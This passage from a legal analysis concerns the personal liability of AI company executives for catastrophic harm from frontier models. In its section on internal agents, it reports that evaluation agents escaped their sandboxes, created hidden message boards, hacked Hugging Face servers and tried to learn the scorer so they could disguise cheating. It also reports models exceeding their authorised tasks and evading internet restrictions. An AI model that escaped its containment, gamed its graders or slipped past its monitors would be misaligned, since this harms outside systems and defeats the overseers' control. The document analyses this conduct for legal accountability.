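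The bill would itself make some executives criminally liable. The US Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully directed a violation of the order could face ten years in prison. But this penalty requires knowing participation, so it would not cover a careless release before any order existed.

The version that Congress eventually considers may be more favorable to states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one, though she had not published the full text. Earlier that month, Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current bill lapses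 when this Congress ends, and Trump could veto a replacement.

In March 2026, the White House proposed that states should not penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This proposal is a greater threat to the rules in earlier sections. If Congress enacted it, the company in the release example could probably defeat a state's negligence claim over the killings. The state might still be able to sue the chief executive, unless the statute also covered officers.

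Industry argues for a single national rule on the grounds that conflicting state requirements are costly, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that the real question was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is strong against fifty different lists of tests but weaker against a duty of due care, because conduct that is careful in one state is usually careful in the next.

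Meanwhile, states are relying on the general laws that the bill would leave in place. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes in October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

### One state's rule and a national release

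Even without a federal statute, the officer could argue that one state is trying to regulate AI for the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this also limits the states. Courts are most hostile to laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, and a testing law that treats all developers alike would not do that.

In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law mainly changed how farmers elsewhere kept their animals. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this effect alone did not make the law unconstitutional. The farmers also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. Five justices rejected this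 argument for different reasons, but six thought that courts should still weigh burdens against benefits in some cases.

A ban on offering an untested frontier model to people in the state would closely resemble the pork law. A chief executive who decided in California to offer the model could still break the law of the state where the company offered it. A ban on training such a model anywhere in the country would be much harder to defend, because it would cover conduct with no connection to the state. Florida's request for an order against developing new models has this problem.

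Her lawyers would say that a model differs from pork because farmers can raise some pigs for California, while a developer usually releases one model everywhere on the same day. The strictest state would then set the date for everyone, they would argue. The state could reply that the company may withhold the model from that state's residents for five weeks and release it elsewhere. That works if the company runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because it cannot then keep copies out of one state. Even so, a court would have to weigh a short delay against preventing mass-casualty harm, and the delay seems unlikely to be "clearly excessive".

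A state should also base the size of its penalties on releases to its own residents or harm within its borders, not on the worldwide launch. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a company in order to change conduct that was lawful in other states.

### Model output and decisions about testing

Section 230 protects platforms only when the information comes from "another" provider. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that an AI company is responsible for creating what its model writes, so the protection doesn't apply. In March 2026 a federal judge took a similar view in *Bouck v. Meta*, where Meta's AI had allegedly written some of the false text in advertisements for an investment fraud. Users had supplied the idea, but the judge considered the new wording Meta's creation.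 He later dismissed the case because federal securities law overrode the claims, as the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains.

Section 230 may still protect a developer when its model only repeats somebody else's text, which matters if OpenAI keeps arguing that ChatGPT supplied just public facts. It would also matter in a state prosecution, because the law's exception for criminal cases covers only federal law. However, the defence has become less useful for avoiding a trial. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protects a company from liability, not from being sued. In Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories*, Masnick objects that the law's main value was in ending weak cases early. The ruling makes a state more likely to get a developer's internal records before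 a judge rules on the defence.

The First Amendment question is more open. In *Garcia*, Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anyone's ideas. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and cites decades of rulings that protect other media from similar claims. The case settled without an appeal ruling on the issue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google failed in July 2026 to end the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by its AI. This further suggests that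 AI output has no blanket protection, though defamation was never fully protected speech.

If higher courts decide that AI output is speech, liability for dangerous information will be hard, but not impossible, to establish. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a murder manual that a killer had followed. But the publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, while the chief executive in the release example had no such intent.

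Her decision to allow one week of tests is easier for a state to regulate, because it is not a statement to anyone. A California judge made a similar distinction in June 2026, when Meta and YouTube tried to overturn a verdict for a young user. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred liability for harm from a platform's design rather than its content. Meta says it expects to win on appeal. The distinction is less clear for a pathogen test, whose purpose is to find out what the model will tell people. A defence lawyer would argue that requiring a test before release amounts to requiring a licence to publish, which courts almost never allow. The state should answer that it is regulating a product's ability to help build a weapon, and should limit the required tests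 to a few dangers of that kind.

Requiring an officer to sign a safety statement raises a separate problem because it compels speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies report on how their services might harm children, because the requirement forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. A statute is safer if it requires the officer to state which tests staff completed and which warnings she answered, rather than whether the model is dangerous.

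### Why Delaware law does not settle the matter

An officer of a Delaware company might also argue that only Delaware can define her duties. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its managers and its shareholders. The rule keeps managers from owing their company conflicting duties in different states. It would prevent Florida from replacing Delaware's oversight duty with a stricter duty to OpenAI's shareholders.

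But the deaths of 60 people in the release example are not an internal affair of the company. The Supreme Court noted in *First National City Bank v. Bancec* (1983) that different principles apply when the rights of outsiders are at issue. California did not need Delaware's permission to penalise officers over a leaking petrol tank, and Florida's negligence law applies to a Delaware company's executive as it does to a local shop manager.

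A badly written state law could still invite the objection. Requiring a company to put a safety expert on its board, for example, changes how it governs itself. A duty to ensure that warnings reach whoever approves a release is less open to the objection because it regulates the release. The state should make clear that officers owe that duty to the public.

### Who pays

Delaware lets a company reimburse an officer for damages, settlements, fines and legal costs if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed her conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think she was breaking the law. A conviction does not automatically disqualify her. The rules are stricter when the company sues her or shareholders sue on its behalf.

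| What the officer owes | Can a Delaware company reimburse her? | Can she insure against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence | Yes, if she meets the good-faith test | Yes, but policies for directors and officers usually exclude bodily injury |
| Damages for recklessness | Perhaps, but conscious disregard for people's lives makes good faith harder to show | Delaware allows it; some other states forbid cover for wilful harm |
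| A civil penalty | Yes, if she meets the good-faith test and no other law forbids it | Policies often exclude penalties, and some states forbid the cover |
| A criminal fine | Only if she also had no reasonable cause to think that she was breaking the law | Rarely |
| Damages to the company in a shareholders' suit | No, only legal costs, and usually not even those if she loses | Yes; insurers paid the whole Boeing settlement |

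The company can also pay an officer's legal fees during the case if she promises to repay them should she be found ineligible for indemnification, and it must cover her costs if she wins.

Delaware also lets a company insure its officers against liabilities that the company itself could not reimburse. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this insurance can cover liability for fraud. Policies normally exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final judgment, so an officer who settles without admitting wrongdoing may keep her coverage. General liability policies may cover bodily injury where directors' policies don't, though insurers have begun to offer versions that exclude generative AI.

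If the warned chief executive lost a negligence case, the company could probably pay the whole judgment, because she could say that she had kept the release date for the company's benefit. If a statute had required the tests, the company could not properly reimburse a criminal fine, because she would have had reason to think that she was breaking the law. A chief executive who was uninformed or misled would have a better claim to reimbursement even then. The limits on reimbursement therefore apply mostly to officers who knew, and a careless officer may pay nothing for breaching a duty of due care that is enforced only through fines and damages.

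Reimbursement doesn't remove all deterrence. A company that has to pay has a reason to supervise its executives, and an insurer may ask about testing before it agrees to cover them. Executives also can't pass on the damage to their reputations or the years of litigation. But company liability already creates most of this pressure, so a personal penalty adds little if the company pays it.

A state should ban reimbursement only for penalties and fines, which it should set in proportion to the officer's pay. A total ban would be a mistake, because victims' families need the company's money and an officer who did nothing wrong needs a lawyer. The federal law against bribing foreign officials already bars a company from paying an individual's fine "directly or indirectly", and the word "indirectly" helps to stop the company from refunding the money as a bonus. The state should also ban insurance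 for the same penalties, as California does for some that its attorney general wins under consumer law.

The officer might object that Delaware law governs reimbursement as an internal affair of the company. The state has a good answer, because Delaware mostly permits rather than requires companies to reimburse such penalties, so a company can obey both laws. If a company's bylaws promise reimbursement whenever Delaware allows it, the statute should expressly override that promise.

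## Applying the rules to decisions about frontier models

An officer whose company's model contributes to many deaths could face legal action by any of nine routes, depending on the state, the company's structure and what the legislature has enacted.

| Route | Who enforces it | Fault required | Link to the act | Main defence | Sanction | New statute needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence under the participation rule | Victims' families; perhaps the state | Lack of due care | She directed, approved or joined in it | Someone else decided | Damages | No |
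| Consumer protection law | Attorney general | Varies; in Florida, "should have known" is enough for penalties | She took part or, in some states, had authority and knew | She had no part in the practice | Civil penalties, injunction | No |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Prosecutor or state agency | None, or negligence | She had power to prevent the violation | She was powerless | Civil penalties, fines, a short prison term | Usually, to create the violation |
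| Homicide | Prosecutor | Recklessness, or criminal negligence in some states | Her own conduct caused the deaths | The danger was too general, or the killer's choice broke the chain | A long prison term | No |
| Catastrophe crimes | Prosecutor | Recklessness | She created the risk or failed to prevent the harm | The risk was not substantial, or a model is not a covered means | Prison | Only in states without one |
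| Officer clause based on knowledge (US mines) | Regulator or prosecutor | Knowledge, or reason to know | She authorised, ordered or carried out the violation | Nothing had warned her | Civil penalties, fines, up to a year in prison | Yes |
| Officer clause based on care (Britain, Australia) | Regulator or prosecutor | Neglect, or lack of due diligence | Her role in the company | She took reasonable steps | Fines, prison, disqualification | Yes |
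| Oversight duty | Shareholders, for the company | Bad faith | Her responsibilities in the company | A reporting system existed | Damages to the company | No |
| Charity law | Attorney general | Disloyalty to the mission, or lack of care | Her seat on the nonprofit's board | She put the mission first | Court orders, removal | No, but a charity must control the developer |

None of these routes makes an officer liable merely because of her title, and in all of them the company's own records will probably be the main evidence. They differ most in how they treat an officer who did not know. She can be liable under negligence law if she took part in the decision, and under the responsible corporate officer doctrine and the care-based clauses even if she did not, though most states would first need a suitable statute for those two. Penalties tend to be lower when less fault is required, so the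 routes that cover careless officers rarely carry a sentence that reflects many deaths.

Four common decisions show how the rules work in practice. In each, an officer's liability depends on what the officer was aware of under a knowledge-based rule, and on what a careful officer would have done and found out under a care-based rule.

### Shortening the tests

Under a knowledge-based rule, the state must prove that the officer knew what the shorter schedule left out. A calendar showing one week of testing doesn't prove this, because one week may be enough for some tests. The state needs the request for more time, her reply and a list of the dangers that staff had not finished testing for. Under a care-based rule, the state can also use her failure to ask questions. If she refused the request within an hour without finding out what the extra weeks were for, that is evidence of carelessness.

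Her lawyers may say that waiting was impractical. The state could answer that extra testing need not prevent a launch, citing OpenAI's treatment of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it expanded its tests (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model less than four weeks later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

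Causation is harder to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that victims will struggle to show that more testing would have prevented their injuries, because nobody can trace the cause through the inner workings of a model. He therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

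That reasoning would help the state in the release example, because the warned chief executive cut short a pathogen test before a pathogen attack. Florida would first have to show that the tests OpenAI allegedly skipped for GPT-4o would have checked whether the model helps with violence. The inference is also a civil rule, so a prosecutor could not count on it in a homicide trial.

### Releasing a model despite a warning

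Safety staff will have some concern about almost every model, so an officer has to judge which warnings should stop a release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the tests that led OpenAI to shelve the model found that it exceeded its authorised tasks and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

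Suppose an officer had released such a model and people had died. Under a knowledge-based rule, the state would have to show that she had seen the results and understood that they indicated a danger, not a nuisance. Under a care-based rule, the questions would be whether a careful officer would have released the model with those results, and whether anyone had checked that the safeguards could contain the behaviour. A threshold written before the tests would be valuable evidence under either rule. If she relaxed it after the model failed, that would show she knew of the failure, and she would have to explain why she no longer thought the original limit was sensible.

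OpenAI's decision does not prove that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have been negligent, since a company may be more careful than the law requires. A release with a known weakness can also be reasonable. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to attempt unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. OpenAI says it had also made that model much harder to trick into helping with forbidden requests. A court would have to weigh the weakness against the safeguards. It should not treat every cancelled launch as setting a new legal minimum, because that would discourage executives from cancelling launches.

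### Running agents internally with reduced safeguards

A developer can cause harm without releasing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe the warnings that preceded the breach.

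| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused, and later rebuilt the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and created a new message board |
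| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 AI agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass off cheating as real solutions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Nobody is known to have been hurt, but an officer would face the same questions about safeguards if agents broke into a hospital and patients died.

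OpenAI ran the tests without all the safeguards of its public products to find out what the models could do. It also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they covered many training runs and not the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

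A knowledge-based claim against an officer looks weak on the public record. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, and nothing published shows that Sam Altman knew about it or about the gap in monitoring.

A claim based on the duty of care would have more support. Measuring what a model can do is a good reason to remove safeguards that make it refuse, but it doesn't seem to justify leaving the model unmonitored. OpenAI could answer that it had tested the sandbox, that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew of, and that its monitors have improved since July. To prove that a particular officer breached the duty, the state would need records of who exempted the evaluations from monitoring, who received the June alert, and who let the tests resume.

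Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The absence of malicious intent would matter to a charge requiring intent, but not to a negligence claim.

States are still working out which law fits. Alabama is investigating OpenAI under the state's consumer protection statute, and its attorney general alleges a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. A consumer protection statute is an awkward fit for an internal test that no customer bought. California's attorney general claims that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release, in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,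 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Ramakrishnan thinks product liability cannot cover internal use but negligence can. An officer clause that applied only to releases would not cover internal use either.

OpenAI has since set a more precise standard that courts could use. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September a different research model got around its internet restrictions during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. The alert may not have belonged in the most severe class, but if it did, a lawyer would ask who was responsible for the delay.

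### Designing how bad news reaches the top

An officer also decides, often by neglect, which warnings reach her. Knowledge-based rules require almost nothing of her until a warning arrives, unless she suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. Under care-based rules, she is judged on whether she built a channel for warnings, tested it and dealt with what came through. Australia's due-diligence duty makes this explicit.

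The July intrusion shows how a warning can reach one part of a company without reaching its decision-makers. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in escalation contributed, and it has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. According to OpenAI (2026), the Safety and Security Committee of its board oversaw the review afterwards. A court judging an officer's care would be more interested in what the committee had heard before the intrusion, and whether anyone had ever sent a trial warning to test how far it would get.

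A channel is also useless if staff are afraid to use it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and the decision was not about raising safety concerns.

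Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers say they coordinated outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that they fear former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". OpenAI says the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described.

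If the researchers are right, whoever approved the dismissals damaged the company's warning system, and a court could treat that as evidence of carelessness in a later disaster. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals enforced a legitimate rule. The investigation file, the wording of the policy and any record of executives approving the contacts with METR would help determine who is right. Either way, a careful officer who learns that her staff may be afraid to report dangers should find out whether they are. She could start by comparing how many concerns they raised before and after the dismissals.

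### What counts as due care

A jury needs a standard to judge whether an officer was careful. Her company's safety framework is the obvious starting point, but because the company wrote it, breaking it is better evidence that she was careless than following it is that she was careful.

Industry custom is a better comparison but not a conclusive one. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had heard the radio forecasts, but neither had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the court reached its decision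 by comparing the cost of a receiver with the cargo it could have saved.

*The T.J. Hooper* would matter if an AI executive argued that agents escape at every company. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said after the July intrusion that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a failing shared across an industry is no excuse if an inexpensive precaution was available. The monitors that OpenAI already owned seem rather like the radios in that case, but a court would need to know how well the monitors worked in July and how much they would have cost to run.

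There is hardly any custom for other precautions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work for safety reasons in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. A jury could not infer from that disagreement that either company was careless.

Following industry custom protects an officer better in a criminal case than in a civil one. If she did what every competitor did, a prosecutor will find it hard to show that her conduct was a gross departure from reasonable care, even if a civil jury might find the whole industry negligent.

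American courts generally do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to improvements the defendant made after an accident, because that would discourage improvements. A plaintiff therefore could not use OpenAI's new monitoring rules directly to show that the company was careless in July. But the rules could help show what was feasible then, if OpenAI disputed that, and what a careful developer should do from now on.

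An outside audit can help an officer, but only on matters the auditors examined. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June, and covered those warnings in its own report. An officer who cited the outside review to show that her company handles early warnings well would be relying on it for something the reviewers had not assessed.

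Government standards can carry some legal weight even when they are voluntary. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as evidence of reasonable practice. In September leaders of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord promising "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge as unenforceable. He is right that nobody can sue merely to enforce a promise that is only "morally binding", but a plaintiff could still cite it as the industry's own view of what care involves. However, both documents are too vague for a jury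 to determine from them whether one week of pathogen tests was enough.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a more specific rule, under which officers and directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This would give juries a definite comparison. It also goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*, because an expensive precaution of doubtful value could bind every comparable developer once one of them adopted it. A defence for officers who could show that the precaution was not worth its cost would fix that.

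### Would a duty to ask discourage asking?

Knowledge-based rules give an officer a reason to stay ignorant. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that AI is weakening ignorance as an excuse. If a company's systems can find a fact in milliseconds, its board will struggle to claim that it could not have known, and avoiding the search might count as wilful blindness. This is persuasive when the company has already recorded the fact, but no search can find a danger that nobody tested for. A court would also still want proof that the officer had deliberately avoided the answer.

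Ramakrishnan worries that liability for carelessness can discourage investigation too. A company that tests its model may produce evidence that the model can cause harm, which helps victims prove causation. The tests may also produce evidence that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). Makers of other dangerous products are also tempted not to test, but regulators often require them to.

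He considers a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the company runs the model on its own computers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used, so publishing can be legally safer for the company even though it is riskier. He thinks strict liability would make this worse, because under a negligence rule a jury can at least hold the careless choice against the company.

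The argument is mainly about companies and applies unevenly to officers. Asking for test results can only add to an officer's risk of liability under a knowledge-based rule. Under a care-based rule, failing to ask is itself a breach, so she is safer asking, provided she would act on a bad answer. An officer who intends to release the model anyway has the most to gain from ignorance, because a written warning would make her conduct reckless rather than careless. Careful officers may also fear written warnings, because a jury that has heard about 60 deaths may think in hindsight that no response was good enough.

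Kierans and colleagues reply that good records reduce liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said that thoroughly documenting governance can lower a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is useful evidence of what these people expect, but it doesn't show how verdicts turn out. Tsetis's claim that personal liability brings problems to light early also has limited support, because it rests on one founder's experience.

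OpenAI's conduct after the July intrusion is some evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's claim. By late August, fifteen attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and Alabama had sent it a subpoena. OpenAI still published a 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts. It conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which is much closer to admitting carelessness.

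But this was one company under intense public pressure, and its victim had already disclosed the attack. The company also faced most of the legal threat. An executive facing prosecution might well have taken a lawyer's advice to say less.

The threat to risky research is more concrete. The July agents escaped from tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities, and the fifteen attorneys general responded by calling on OpenAI to halt its internal cybersecurity evaluations immediately. A rule that punished an officer whenever such a test went wrong would discourage the work that finds dangers before release. A duty of due care can avoid this by allowing dangerous tests as long as the officer contains and monitors them properly.

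There is less evidence about recruitment. The British regulator warned that senior managers might refuse responsibility for safety, but this was its judgment rather than a measured effect. Heads of safety are the most likely to be deterred, because they receive every warning but may have no power to stop a release. A statute can reduce their risk by limiting liability to officers with that power and by protecting anyone who passed a warning to their superiors in writing.

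Ramakrishnan also suggests making officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent investigators, which would make it risky for them not to look. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and he wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate. His doubt supports pairing liability with compulsory tests, so that an officer cannot reduce her legal risk by skipping them. Returning to a knowledge-based rule would not address his concern, because that rule gives officers a stronger incentive not to ask.
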